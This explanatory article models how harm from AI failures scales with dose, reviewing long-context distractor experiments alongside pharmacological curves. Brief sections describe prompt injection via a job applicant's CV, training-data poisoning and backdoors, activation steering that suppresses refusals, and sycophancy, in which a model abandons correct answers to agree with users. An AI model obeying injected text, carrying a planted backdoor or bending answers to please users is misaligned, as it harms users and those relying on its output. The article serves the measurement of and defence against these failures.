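# Saturating dose-response curves in AI failures: how much harm the first exposures do

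## What does it mean for an AI failure to have a dose-response curve?

A dose-response curve is a graph that relates the amount of an exposure to the size of its effect. Pharmacologists draw these curves for medicines, and toxicologists for poisons and radiation. They can also describe how a language model fails. A language model, the kind of AI system that runs a chatbot, takes in text (its context) and produces more text. Misleading passages in that context, or bad examples in the data used to train the model, make its output worse. The dose is the amount of bad material, and the response is the harm that researchers measure, such as lost accuracy or the share of attacks that succeed.

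The shape of the curve matters most when someone tries to remove the source of the harm, because it determines how much a partial cleanup helps. Suppose a company filters the documents its model reads and removes 90% of the misleading ones. If harm is proportional to dose, this removes 90% of the harm. But Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, hid one useful passage among many others in long contexts, varied the share of misleading passages, and concluded that removing 90% of them "may recover only a fraction of the lost performance". On other curves, the same cut would remove nearly all the harm, or even make it worse.

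### Four failures and their units of dose

Gao and colleagues studied **misleading context**. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), fetching documents and giving them to a model as context for its answer. The search often returns hard distractors, which are passages that are relevant to the question but do not contain the answer. These compete with the passage that does. The natural dose is the number of hard distractors, or their share of the context.

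**Prompt injection** means hiding instructions in data that a model reads, so that it acts for the attacker. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to assess whether a CV meets the requirements. The applicant writes the CV and can put instructions in it. Here the dose is the number of injected instructions, or the number of attempts if the attacker can keep trying. The usual response is the attack success rate, which *LongPIBench* (2026), a set of prompt-injection tests for long contexts, defines as the fraction of contaminated inputs on which the injected task succeeds. The response can be above zero even when the dose is zero. In the benchmark's paper-review task, the model produced the output the attacker wanted about 3% of the time without any injection.

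**Data poisoning** happens earlier, when an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, sometimes to create a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Researchers state the dose as a number of examples or as a share of the data, and the shares vary widely. Vassilev, in a presentation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says that poisoning only about 0.001% of the data can induce failures. *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination* (2025) reports results for contamination of 25% to 100% of the data in fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training.

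**Sycophancy** is giving up or bending a correct answer to agree with the user. The dose is the number of turns in which the user objects or, in experiments with several speakers, the number of peers who give the wrong answer. The response is the share of correct answers that the model abandons.

The dose can be measured as a count of documents or as a share of the training set, and a curve that looks steep in one unit can look ordinary in the other. Pelikan (1995), in *Pharmacology Glossary*, makes the same distinction for drugs, between an absolute dose and a dose relative to body weight. A share of 0.001% is ten documents in a training set of a million and ten thousand in a set of a billion. The count matters to an attacker who has to write the documents.

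### The shapes a curve can take

The simplest shape is a **straight line**, h(n) = an, where n is the dose, h(n) is the harm and a is the harm that each unit adds. Radiation regulators favour it. *Low-Dose radiation risk in medicine* (Jafarian-Dehkordi and Hoeschen, 2025) presents it alongside alternatives, including a "supra-linear" curve, on which low doses carry more risk than the line predicts. Scientists have argued for decades over which is right, largely because risks at very low doses are too small to measure and they have to extrapolate from higher ones. Researchers who study language models can usually measure the effect of a low dose directly, by running it thousands of times and counting the failures.

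Pharmacologists also began with straight lines. For the muscle relaxant tubocurarine, according to *Application of Pharmacokinetic-Pharmacodynamic Modeling in Drug Delivery*, the line held only while the effect stayed below about 20% of its maximum. They moved to a **saturating curve**, whose basic form is

h(n) = n / (n + K).

Harm runs from 0 towards a maximum of 1, and K is the dose that produces half of the maximum. The curve rises steeply and then flattens. *Drug Combinations* explains that drugs produce this curve because a tissue has a limited number of receptors, and once the drug occupies them all, more of it has nothing to bind to. A language model has no such receptors, so the formula can describe its failures, but the flattening needs a different explanation.

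Adding an exponent m gives the **Hill curve**, h(n) = nᵐ / (nᵐ + Kᵐ). Archibald Hill devised it in 1910 to describe how oxygen binds to haemoglobin, which carries up to four oxygen molecules. As *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) explains, m is above 1 when binding one molecule makes it easier for another to bind. The curve is then S-shaped, staying near zero at first, rising steeply and flattening at the top, so it can describe a threshold curve.

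Under a **power law**, h(n) = cnᵃ with a between 0 and 1, harm grows more and more slowly as the dose rises but never levels off. If a is one half, quadrupling the dose doubles the harm, however large the dose is. A failure rate cannot exceed 100%, so a power law can describe one only over part of the dose range.

The table gives invented examples. The straight line rises 5 percentage points per exposure, and the power law is scaled to reach 100% at dose 20.

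| Curve | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 5 | Dose 20 | First exposure's share of the harm at dose 20 | Harm removed by cutting the dose from 20 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, n/20 | 5% | 10% | 25% | 100% | 5% | 90% |
| Saturating, K = 1 | 50% | 67% | 83% | 95% | 53% | 30% |
| Saturating, K = 5 | 17% | 29% | 50% | 80% | 21% | 64% |
| Hill, K = 5, m = 3 | 0.8% | 6% | 50% | 98% | 0.8% | 94% |
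| Power law, √(n/20) | 22% | 32% | 50% | 100% | 22% | 68% |

On the straight line, the first of twenty exposures accounts for a twentieth of the harm. On the saturating curve with K = 1, it accounts for just over half, and cutting the dose by 90% removes less than a third of the harm. These results for the saturating curve depend on K, because the first exposure produces 1/(1 + K) of the maximum harm. With K = 100, that is about 1%, even though the curve still saturates. To answer its question, the company therefore needs to know the dose at which the curve saturates as well as that it does.

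The last three rows all give 50% at dose 5, so an experiment that tested only that dose could not distinguish them. Yet the first exposure does more than twenty times as much harm under the power law as under the Hill curve. A deep cut in dose also helps most under the Hill curve, where going from 20 to 2 removes 94% of the harm. Going from 20 to 10 removes only about 10%, because both doses lie on the flat top of the curve.

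Finally, a curve can **rise and then fall**. One formula is h(n) = (n/m)·exp(1 − n/m), which peaks at dose m. With the peak at 5, harm is 73% of its maximum at dose 2 and 20% at dose 20, so cutting the dose by 90%, from 20 to 2, would more than triple the harm. According to Pelikan's glossary, a change of direction suggests that more than one active agent or effect is involved. Repetition might, for example, mislead a language model at low doses but reveal the manipulation at high ones. Toxicologists have long disagreed about a related pattern, hormesis, in which a small dose has the opposite effect to a large one. Mushak (2007), in *Hormesis and Its Place in Nonmonotonic Dose–Response Relationships*, objected that hormesis still lacked a stable definition and a clear mechanism. *Leveraging ontologies to predict biological activity of chemicals across genes* (2025) notes that the standard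 curves in toxicology software, including the Hill and power functions, generally cannot capture a response that changes direction. An analysis that fits only those curves will therefore miss a reversal.

### Potency and efficacy

Two attacks can differ in potency, which is how little of each an attacker needs, or in efficacy, which is the most harm each can do at any dose. Multiplying the saturating formula by a ceiling H allows for both, giving h(n) = Hn/(n + K). A low K means high potency, and a high H means high efficacy.

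One attack might have a ceiling of 20% and K = 1, and another a ceiling of 90% and K = 10. After one exposure, the first would succeed 10% of the time and the second 8%. After twenty exposures, the rates would be 19% and 60%. A defender who expects many exposures but tests only one would wrongly rank the first attack as the greater threat. Drug developers make a version of this mistake when they assume that the most potent drug is the best one, according to *Gaps and paths forward in cancer pharmacology and translational research*.

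Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, shows the problem in real language models. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed direction to its internal activations, and the dose is the strength of the addition. Pinto compared the effect in ordinary chat with the effect when the same model worked as an agent, using tools over several steps. Earlier work had summarised the difference as a single ratio, the agent effect divided by the chat effect. Pinto tested the whole range of doses and found that in all five scored cases, the ratio was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. For OLMo-2-7B, in the test where steering suppressed refusals, it went from 3.9 to 0.6. Whether agents looked more or less susceptible than chatbots therefore depended on the dose tested. In most cases, the midpoint, which is the dose that produces half of the full effect,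 differed between chat and agent use. The fitted ceilings were almost identical, though Pinto declines to conclude from this that the achievable effects were equal.

### Why repeated exposures flatten by themselves

A curve can flatten even though every exposure is exactly as dangerous as the one before. Suppose that each exposure has the same chance q of causing a failure, whatever happened earlier. The chance of getting through one exposure is 1 − q. The chance of getting through n of them is (1 − q)ⁿ. The cumulative failure rate, meaning the share of cases that have failed at least once by then, is therefore

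1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q = 0.3, the formula gives 30% after one exposure, 51% after two and 66% after three. Out of 100 cases, 30 fail at the first exposure. Only 70 remain at the second, and 30% of them, or 21, fail. At the third, about 15 of the remaining 49 fail. Each increase is smaller than the last because fewer cases are left to fail, so a flattening curve is not by itself evidence that early exposures differ from later ones.

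The per-exposure failure rate, which is the number of new failures divided by the number of cases that had not yet failed, shows whether later exposures add less harm than they would if exposures were independent. In the example it is 30% every time, so they do not. If it were 30%, 10% and 3% instead, the cumulative rate after three exposures would be 39%, and the later exposures would be adding less. Even then, the exposures themselves might not have weakened, because the most vulnerable cases fail first and the remaining ones are more resistant.

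Epidemiologists have used this reasoning for decades and call it the independent action hypothesis. In their version, each bacterium independently has a constant chance r of starting an infection, so the infection rate at an average dose D is 1 − exp(−rD). Conlan, Line and colleagues (2011), in *Transmission and dose–response experiments for social animals*, point out that this curve looks S-shaped on the logarithmic dose axis that researchers usually choose. An S on such a plot therefore doesn't prove that there is a threshold, but its steepness is informative. Independent action with equally susceptible hosts gives a slope of about 0.8 at half-height, meaning 80 percentage points per tenfold increase in dose. A steeper curve suggests that the bacteria help one another, and a shallower one suggests that some hosts are more susceptible than others. However, the curve also becomes steeper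 when chickens that share a pen infect one another.

Independence can also fail in the direction opposite to early saturation. In *Bacterial Cooperation Causes Systematic Errors in Pathogen Risk Assessment*, Cornforth, Matthews and colleagues (2015) fed moth larvae a fixed dose of 900 bacterial spores and varied the amount of bacterial toxin. At low doses, deaths rose more sharply than the independent formula allows, with each unit of toxin contributing more as the dose went up. They then fitted independent-action curves to results for the ordinary bacterium, using only the higher doses, and extrapolated downwards. At the next dose below the fitted range, the predicted death rate was 87% too high in one experiment and 161% too high in the other. The same problem applies fairly directly to AI failures, because researchers can't estimate the effect of the first exposure from a curve measured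 at high doses without assuming the curve's shape at low doses.

### Three meanings of "the first exposures dominate"

Someone who says this may mean only that **the first unit has the largest marginal effect**, meaning it adds more harm than any later unit. This is a weak claim because it holds for every curve of the form n/(n + K), even with K = 100. It also holds for the cumulative rate for independent, equally strong exposures.

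A more interesting claim is that **a small share of the contamination causes most of the loss**. Gao and colleagues measure this with a drop ratio, which is the accuracy lost between 0% and 10% hard distractors divided by the accuracy lost between 0% and 100%. If accuracy fell in a straight line, the ratio would be 0.1. In one of their tests, the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a ratio of 0.58, so more than half of the damage came from the first tenth of the dose. That tenth was still roughly a hundred passages, because the context held 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) and each passage had about 100 to 150. The drop ratio can also be high even if the first passage does almost nothing. If harm followed the table's Hill curve, with the dose in percent of the context, the drop ratio would be 0.89, but the first 1% of contamination would produce less than 1% of the harm.

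The third meaning is that **one exposure is sufficient**. This matters most in security, where a single leaked password may be all an attacker wants. But "sufficient" can mean that one exposure usually causes a failure or merely that it can. The independent action hypothesis assumes only that one bacterium can start an infection, however unlikely that is. If q is one in a thousand, a single exposure can cause a failure, but fewer than 10% of cases have failed after a hundred exposures, and the curve is almost a straight line up to that point.

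## How much harm do the first misleading passages in a long context do?

In most of the long contexts that researchers have measured, the first misleading passages do far more harm than they would if harm rose in proportion to their number. Researchers are less certain how few passages are enough to have this effect. Gao and colleagues have the most detailed measurements, but in their main result "the first" means about a hundred passages out of a thousand. In *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a single bad item among twenty, which did a lot of damage to some models and fairly little to others.

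### The "first drop of ink" experiment

Gao and colleagues built each test from a question, a gold passage (the one that contains the answer) and enough other passages to reach one of six context lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The questions came from four public sets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA. HotpotQA is the hardest because its questions require the model to combine several facts.

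The other passages were of three kinds. Easy distractors repeated a few filler sentences about the colour of the grass and the sky, and random distractors were arbitrary passages from Wikipedia. To get hard distractors, the researchers ran a keyword search of Wikipedia for each question, then used gpt-4o-mini to remove every passage that contained the answer. They raised the share of hard distractors from 0% to 100% and filled the rest of the space with either easy or random ones. The length and the gold passage stayed the same, so any fall in accuracy had to come from the change in the surrounding passages. They also shuffled the passages, since a model's accuracy depends on where in the context the answer lies.

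Each setting had 200 questions, and gpt-4o-mini graded the answers. Gao and colleagues had first tried simple text matching, but it wrongly rejected 36 of 200 HotpotQA answers, for example when the model wrote a number as a word. They checked 400 of gpt-4o-mini's grades by hand and found 17 correct answers that it had marked wrong. With 200 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 70% is about three percentage points, so small bumps in any one curve could be noise.

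Gao and colleagues highlight a result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Natural Questions, at 128,000 tokens and with easy distractors as the filler. Accuracy fell from 68% with no hard distractors to 45.5% when they made up 10% of the distractors, and was 32.5% at 100%. The first 10% therefore accounted for 22.5 of the 35.5 points lost, a drop ratio of 0.63. Gao and colleagues report 0.58, which is the ratio if the calculation ends at 90% hard distractors instead of 100%. Both ratios are about six times the 0.1 that a straight line would give.

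The table gives the drop ratios for all four models at this length, calculated from the published accuracies, with the total loss in percentage points in brackets.

| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.82 (32.5) | 0.77 (43.5) | 0.60 (30) | 0.76 (33) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 (35.5) | 0.82 (49) | 0.67 (58) | 0.67 (50) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 (25) | 0.68 (18.5) | 0.79 (17) | 1.02 (22) |
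| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.50 (14) | 0.32 (12.5) | 0.22 (18) | 0.67 (21) |

The ratios range from 0.22 to 1.02, all well above 0.1. Qwen3-Next-80B, by far the largest model, has the lowest ratio on three of the four datasets. On PopQA it still answered 94% of questions correctly at a 10% share, down from 98%, and its accuracy fell more between 10% and 20% than it had up to 10%. One model is not enough to show that size flattens the start of the curve, but the strongest examples of the effect come from small models.

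The pattern is also weaker in short contexts. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, the ratio was 0.24 at 4,000 tokens, 0.50 at 64,000 and 0.63 at 128,000. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions, it varied erratically, from −0.08 at 4,000 tokens to 0.65 at 8,000 and 0.14 at 16,000. The ratio was negative at 4,000 tokens because the model got one more question right at 10% than at 0%. That value is mostly noise, since the denominator, the model's total loss, was only 6.5 points.

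### Misleading passages or just real ones?

The filler is one sentence repeated hundreds of times, so the gold passage is easy to spot as the only real prose in the context. Replacing filler with Wikipedia passages removes that advantage, so some of the loss in the headline figure might occur even if nothing in those passages were misleading.

The experiment also tested contexts in which the only distractors were random passages. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, accuracy was 68% with easy filler, 44.5% with random passages and about 32% with hard distractors. So replacing the filler with ordinary, unrelated text caused roughly two thirds of the loss seen with hard distractors. For Qwen3-Next-80B on HotpotQA, accuracy dropped from 90% to 69% with either random or hard passages.

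The mixtures of random and hard distractors test misleading content more cleanly, and early saturation mostly persists with them. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B had drop ratios of 0.83 on Natural Questions, 0.61 on TriviaQA and 0.80 on PopQA. Qwen3-Next-80B had 0.63 on Natural Questions and 0.50 on PopQA, both higher than with the easy filler. The HotpotQA ratios are not evidence of a steep curve, because they divide by an overall change close to zero. Llama-3.1-8B ended only one point below where it started, which gives a ratio of 5.5, and Qwen3-Next-80B ended half a point above, which gives −4.

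### From a hundred passages to one

The drop ratio cannot show the effect of a single passage, because the first 10% is about a hundred passages. Gao and colleagues also tested shares of 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%. At 128,000 tokens, 1% is about ten passages. With easy distractors as the filler, those ten caused 45% to 63% of the total loss in Llama-3.2-1B, depending on the dataset, and 6% to 32% in Qwen3-Next-80B. In the headline case, Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, they caused none. Accuracy was 69% with about ten hard distractors, a point higher than with none, and 52.5% with about twenty. That looks more like a low threshold than a curve that is steepest at the origin. On the other three datasets, however, about a third of the same model's total loss had already occurred at 1%.

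In shorter contexts, the smallest shares of hard distractors come closer to a single passage. A context of 4,000 tokens holds only about thirty passages, so 1%, 2% and 3% would all round up to one. The results fit this reading, since with the easy filler both Llama models scored within a point of the same accuracy at all three shares on every dataset. At 8,000 tokens, 1% would likewise be one passage out of about sixty. If so, that passage lowered Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy by an average of 9 points across the four datasets, or 27% of its total loss. The other three models lost 1 to 3 points, or 12% to 16% of their totals. If harm were proportional to the number of distractors, one passage would account for less than 2% of the total loss. These are estimates from inferred counts, and only the loss for Llama-3.2-1B is clearly larger than chance variation. Still, they suggest that one hard distractor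 does several times its proportional share of the harm, though it rarely changes an answer in the larger models.

### One false item among twenty

Wang and colleagues' Poisoned Context Testbed pairs 7,607 questions with about 45,000 short pieces of text, some useful and some that they call inappropriate. The inappropriate ones come from existing datasets and contain fake news, false statements of fact, hate speech or private personal details. For the dose-response curves, each context had twenty segments of standard length. The researchers replaced useful segments with inappropriate ones in steps of one segment (5%), up to nineteen. They rotated the segments through all positions so that the order would not favour either kind.

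GPT-4o scored each answer on how closely it matched a reference answer and how free it was of the inappropriate material. Response quality is the average of these two scores. GPT-4o was also tested, and its response quality fell by 23% when a single item of fake news appeared among twenty accurate pieces.

Wang and colleagues published full curves for several smaller models. They also ran a programming version, in which a model had to write a function with the help of code blocks, some of which had bugs. The last column of the table gives the share of the total fall that occurred in the first 5% step, which would be about 5% if the curve were a straight line.

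| Model | 0% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 95% | Share of the fall in the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 88% |
| Qwen2 | 74.1 | 61.9 | 59.2 | 55.2 | 47.8 | 46% |
| Phi-2 | 72.1 | 66.0 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 52.5 | 31% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (code) | 100 | 90 | 83 | 65 | 38 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (code) | 97 | 95 | 85 | 87 | 76 | 10% |

Wang and colleagues describe all of these as one pattern, a sharp early drop followed by diminishing harm. Llama-3.2 fits that well, since one bad segment lowered its score by 7 points and the next eighteen made almost no difference. The others fit less well. Phi-2 dropped at the first segment, stayed nearly level until 75% contamination and then lost another 11 points by 90%. GPT-3.5-Turbo kept getting worse across the whole range, and most of its loss came after the first quarter of the dose. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B,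 the second step did five times as much harm as the first. The first step did more than its proportional share of the harm in all five models, but it did most of the harm only in Llama-3.2.

The harm also depended on the kind of content. In a separate test where two of the five segments were inappropriate, the four small models scored between 89 and 94 for keeping hate speech out of their answers, but only 29 to 60 for keeping out private details. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training had already taught the models to resist hate speech. A curve averaged over different kinds of content may not describe any one of them.

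### Do the two experiments measure the same thing?

Both experiments keep the context the same size and replace good or neutral material with bad. In both, the curve is usually steepest early on. They differ in other ways that affect how far the results of one can support those of the other.

Gao and colleagues studied distraction by ordinary Wikipedia text, where a model fails by missing the answer or picking something else from the text. In the testbed, much of the bad material is false, so a model can fail by treating it as true. It can also fail by repeating something private or offensive, even if it makes no factual error. So a 23% fall in response quality is not comparable to a 23-point fall in accuracy.

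The studies also differ at the high ends of their curves. Gao and colleagues always kept the gold passage in the context. Wang and colleagues removed a useful segment for each bad one they added, so only one useful segment remained at 95%. The later losses in their study therefore combine the harm from adding bad text with the harm from removing good text, which may be why Phi-2 declined again near the end. If so, the first bad segment accounts for a larger share of the harm from bad text alone than the table implies.

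The two experiments measured dose in different units, and the available data do not settle whether the count or the share of misleading material matters. One segment in twenty and one hard distractor in a context of 128,000 tokens are both a count of one, but the first is a share of 5% and the second a share of 0.1%, which neither experiment tested. Gao and colleagues explain their curve by competition for the model's attention, which would make the share important. Wang and colleagues explain theirs by an analogy with how animals learn associations.

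### Results from newer models

Apart from GPT-4o, the models in these experiments were small or are now old. The closest thing to a replication on newer models suggests the opposite. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) asked 270 questions about long documents and added zero, two or four documents on the same topic that did not contain the answer. As a control, they added equally long documents chosen without regard to topic.

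| Model | No added documents | Two on the same topic | Four on the same topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 73.7% | 70.7% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 73.3% | 68.2% |

The second pair of documents did slightly more harm than the first to gpt-5-mini and almost five times as much to grok-4.3, while gemini-3.5-flash barely changed. None of these results looks like early saturation. The first two added documents already made up two thirds of the collection, so if the curve flattened after the first tenth, nearly all of the loss should have appeared with the first pair.

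But the contexts grew as Luo and colleagues added documents, so the totals include the effect of extra length. The comparison with the control documents removes most of that effect. Two same-topic documents lowered gpt-5-mini's score by 3.0 points more than the controls did, and four lowered it by 4.1 points more, so the curve flattens a little. With 270 questions and a single run, these differences are too small to distinguish a straight line from a gently saturating curve. The experiment does show that the total harm was modest. Even four long same-topic documents lowered these models' scores by no more than about 6 points, whereas Qwen2.5-7B lost 35 or more on every dataset at 128,000 tokens.

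Unrelated text seems to do little harm to recent models. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning over networks of linked facts, GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 38% and 44% as filler expanded the context from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini-3.8-Flash fell from 71% to 60%, but the change was not statistically significant. Changing the type of filler, such as from essays to code or Wikipedia text, had no obvious effect either. If this holds more widely, the harm that random passages did to Qwen2.5-7B may be largely a weakness of older, smaller models. These results do not measure the effect of hard distractors.

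A distractor can be hard because of its format rather than its topic. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) gave three models 300 short records and asked for a fact from one of them. Claude Sonnet 4 answered perfectly when the other records were unrelated, covered the same subject, or even concerned people with the same surname. Its accuracy fell to 89% when all the records followed the same template. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only to 97%, which was not a significant change. A count of "misleading passages" therefore depends on what the experimenter considers misleading, and two studies can report different curves because some passages mislead more strongly than others.

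Ghaffari and colleagues also hid several decoy facts in passages of different lengths and asked GPT-4o for the true fact. It answered correctly in all ten trials with 100 sentences and in eight of ten at each of 300, 500 and 1,000 sentences. They note that this looks like a threshold followed by a plateau. But it is weak evidence for any shape, because the drop is only two wrong answers at each longer length, and the experiment varied the number of sentences rather than the number of decoys alone.

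Other recent work shows large effects at a single dose. The developers of a language model released in November 2026 gave it documents that were related to a question but did not answer it. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the model's scores fell by 30% to 40% compared with answering from memory. After training on examples with such documents, the fall was 10%. Training can evidently reduce the harm a lot, but results from one dose cannot show whether it also changes the shape of the dose-response curve.

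Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, tested the effect of a single passage on its own. They asked models to choose between a more and a less cautious option in 24 everyday business decisions, with or without a short account of how things had gone elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol made the less cautious choice about half the time without an account, and almost never after reading one about failures. Claude Opus 4.7 shifted by about 40 points in either direction, depending on whether the account described failure or success. These decisions had no right answer, and an account of failure is arguably a reason for caution, so the shifts are not all errors. But Zheng and colleagues also found errors when five open-weight models had to pick the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. Reviews of irrelevant features, such as the packaging, more than doubled the probability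 of a wrong choice.

One misleading passage can therefore still substantially change a current model's answers when it is the only outside material. It may not have the same effect among a thousand others, and none of these studies measured a full dose-response curve for a leading 2026 model.

In practice, the search system sets the dose, and better search does not necessarily lower it. In *Haystack Engineering*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on contexts that different search methods had assembled from Wikipedia. Methods that match meaning found harder distractors than methods that match keywords. The researchers then had the models work in several rounds, rewriting the search query and summarising their findings each time. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went wrong as their early mistakes fed into later searches. When a model searches repeatedly, the first misleading passage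 can lead it to others, and an experiment that fixes the context in advance will miss that part of the harm.

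## Why would the first misleading passages do the most harm?

There are at least three possible explanations. Gao and colleagues attribute the early drop to attention, the calculation that determines how much each part of the context affects the model's next word. Wang and colleagues explain it with a rule from research on animal learning. A third, simpler explanation is that once one misleading passage has produced a wrong answer, further passages can't make that answer more wrong. All three can produce a curve that rises steeply and then flattens, so we can't tell from the shape alone which is right.

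### Attention as shares of a fixed total

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each one, it gives every earlier token a score, called a logit, for how well that token matches what it needs next. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If token j has the score z_j, then

weight of token j = exp(z_j) / (the sum of exp(z) over all tokens).

The weights set how much each token contributes to the result. Since they add up to 1, one token can gain weight only if others lose it. The exponential also turns small differences in score into large differences in weight. A token that scores one point higher than another gets 2.7 times its weight, and a token that scores seven points higher gets about 1,100 times.

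Gao and colleagues illustrate this with a score of 9 for the correct passage, 8 for a hard distractor and 1 for an easy one. If each passage counts as a single token and there are only a few easy distractors, the correct passage starts with almost all of the weight. One hard distractor cuts its weight to 73%, a second to 58% and a third to 48%. Ten leave it with 21%. The first hard distractor lowers the correct passage's weight by 27 percentage points and the third by only 10, although both have the same score.

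*Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) models how extra text dilutes attention by assuming that every token matches equally well, so a passage's expected attention equals its share of the text. Under this assumption, a passage of 125 tokens in a context of 128,000 would get 0.1% of the attention. Swapping an easy distractor for a hard one of the same length would change nothing, so the dose-response curve would be flat. The attention explanation therefore depends on hard distractors scoring much higher than whatever they replace.

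### The attention left for the correct passage

Gao and colleagues define a distractor's margin as the correct passage's average score minus the distractor's. They write Δe for the average margin of easy distractors and Δh for that of hard ones. If hard distractors make up a share p of the distractor text, the attention left for the correct passage is

A(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c).

We get this formula by dividing the correct passage's exponentials by the sum of all the exponentials, then dividing the top and bottom by the correct passage's exponentials. The 1 represents the correct passage. The constant a is the weight the distractors would have relative to the correct passage if they were all easy, and b is the weight they would have if they were all hard. The constant c covers everything else, such as the question and the instructions.

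The denominator is D(p) = 1 + a + c + p(b − a), and the slope of A(p) is −(b − a)/D(p)². If b is greater than a, the slope is negative, so each increase in the hard share lowers the attention on the correct passage. D(p) also grows with p, so the fall is steepest at p = 0 and then flattens. The second derivative, 2(b − a)²/D(p)³, is positive, so the curve is convex.

Rearranging the formula shows that the passage has lost a fraction p/(p + K) of its initial attention, where K = (1 + a + c)/(b − a). This is the basic saturating curve, and K is the hard share at which half of that attention is gone. If b is only slightly larger than a, K is large and the curve is nearly straight. A steep early drop therefore depends on the size of the margins as well as on convexity.

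### Measuring the margins

A model runs many attention calculations in parallel, in units called heads. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified a small set, called retrieval heads, that locate answers. According to *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), researchers find these heads by hiding an answer in irrelevant text and checking which heads give the most weight to the exact token the model is copying. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead chose heads by how much attention flowed from the question to the relevant text.

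Gao and colleagues adapted that second method. They used the raw scores because at 128,000 tokens many of the weights were too small for the computer to represent. For each setting, they chose the heads with 50 questions and measured the margins on the other 150, to avoid picking heads that scored well by chance. In Llama-3.1-8B, the easy margin was about 7 to 10 and the hard margin about 2 to 3. The gap averaged 5.83, so b/a is exp(5.83), which means a token in a hard distractor draws about 340 times as much attention as one in the filler.

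At p = 10%, hard distractors would have a relative weight of 0.1 × 340 = 34, and easy ones 0.9. Hard distractors would therefore receive about 97% of the attention that goes to distractors. If a and b are both much larger than 1, as Gao and colleagues assume for long contexts, the correct passage would keep 1/(0.9 + 34), or about 3%, of the attention it had at p = 0. About 97% of the attention it would lose between p = 0 and p = 100% would be lost by p = 10%.

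However, the published formula omits the length of the correct passage. It sets a = T × exp(−Δe), where T is the number of distractor tokens, which compares all the distractor tokens with a single token of the correct passage. The correct passage has about 125 tokens, so a and b should both be about 125 times smaller. Their ratio is still 340, but the 1 in the denominator is no longer negligible. With a hard margin of 2.5, an easy margin of 8.33 and c set to zero, a is about 0.25 and b about 84. At p = 10%, the correct passage then keeps 13% of its initial attention, and 88% of the total loss has already occurred.

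The table compares both versions with the accuracy Llama-3.1-8B lost on Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, with easy filler. Each figure is a share of the total loss as hard distractors increase from 0% to 100%.

| Hard distractors | Attention loss, published formula | Attention loss, corrected for passage length | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 77% | 41% | 6% |
| 2% | 87% | 58% | 20% |
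| 5% | 95% | 78% | 44% |
| 10% | 97% | 88% | 58% |
| 20% | 99% | 94% | 66% |

The correction also improves the theory's account of context length. If the margins stay the same, the published formula puts 95% of the attention loss in the first tenth even at 4,000 tokens. The corrected formula puts 29% there at 4,000 tokens, 81% at 64,000 and 88% at 128,000. The measured drop ratios for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions rose similarly, from 0.24 to 0.50 to 0.63, though that is a different model and nobody has published its margins.

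On the corrected figures, a single hard distractor does little. With a margin of 2.5, it draws 8% as much attention as the correct passage, and adding one to a context of about a thousand passages lowers the correct passage's attention from 80% to 75%. It would take about twelve to draw as much attention as the correct passage. The theory therefore explains why a small share of hard distractors could do most of the harm, but it gives no reason to expect that a single one usually would.

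### Why accuracy falls more slowly than attention

Even the corrected formula predicts that far more of the loss comes in the first tenth than the 58% measured for Llama-3.1-8B, mainly because the theory does not model how accuracy depends on attention. With only hard distractors, the formula gives the correct passage about 1% of the attention, yet the model still answered 62% of the questions correctly. It may need only a little attention to find some answers, and it may have learned others in training. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* suggests that, for questions that combine several facts, success is proportional to the attention share raised to the power of the number of facts. Accuracy would then fall faster than attention, which would widen the gap between the formula and the measured result.

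Averaging the scores within each passage causes a second problem. If a passage has two tokens with scores of 0 and 6, their combined weight is about 404, almost all of it from the second token. Two tokens that each had the average score of 3 would have a combined weight of about 40. A passage with one strongly matching name can therefore draw far more attention than we would predict from its average score. This is true of both correct passages and distractors, so the direction of the error is unclear.

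The margins also change with p. The gap between them fell from 8.0 when 1% of the distractors were hard to 4.1 when 90% were. Gao and colleagues argue that this strengthens their explanation, because the first hard distractors have the greatest advantage over easy ones. But how much attention the correct passage loses to hard distractors depends on Δh, not on the gap. Since Δh stayed between about 2 and 3, most of the change must have come from Δe, the margin for easy distractors. Easy distractors hardly matter once there are many hard ones, so the shrinking gap adds little support for the explanation.

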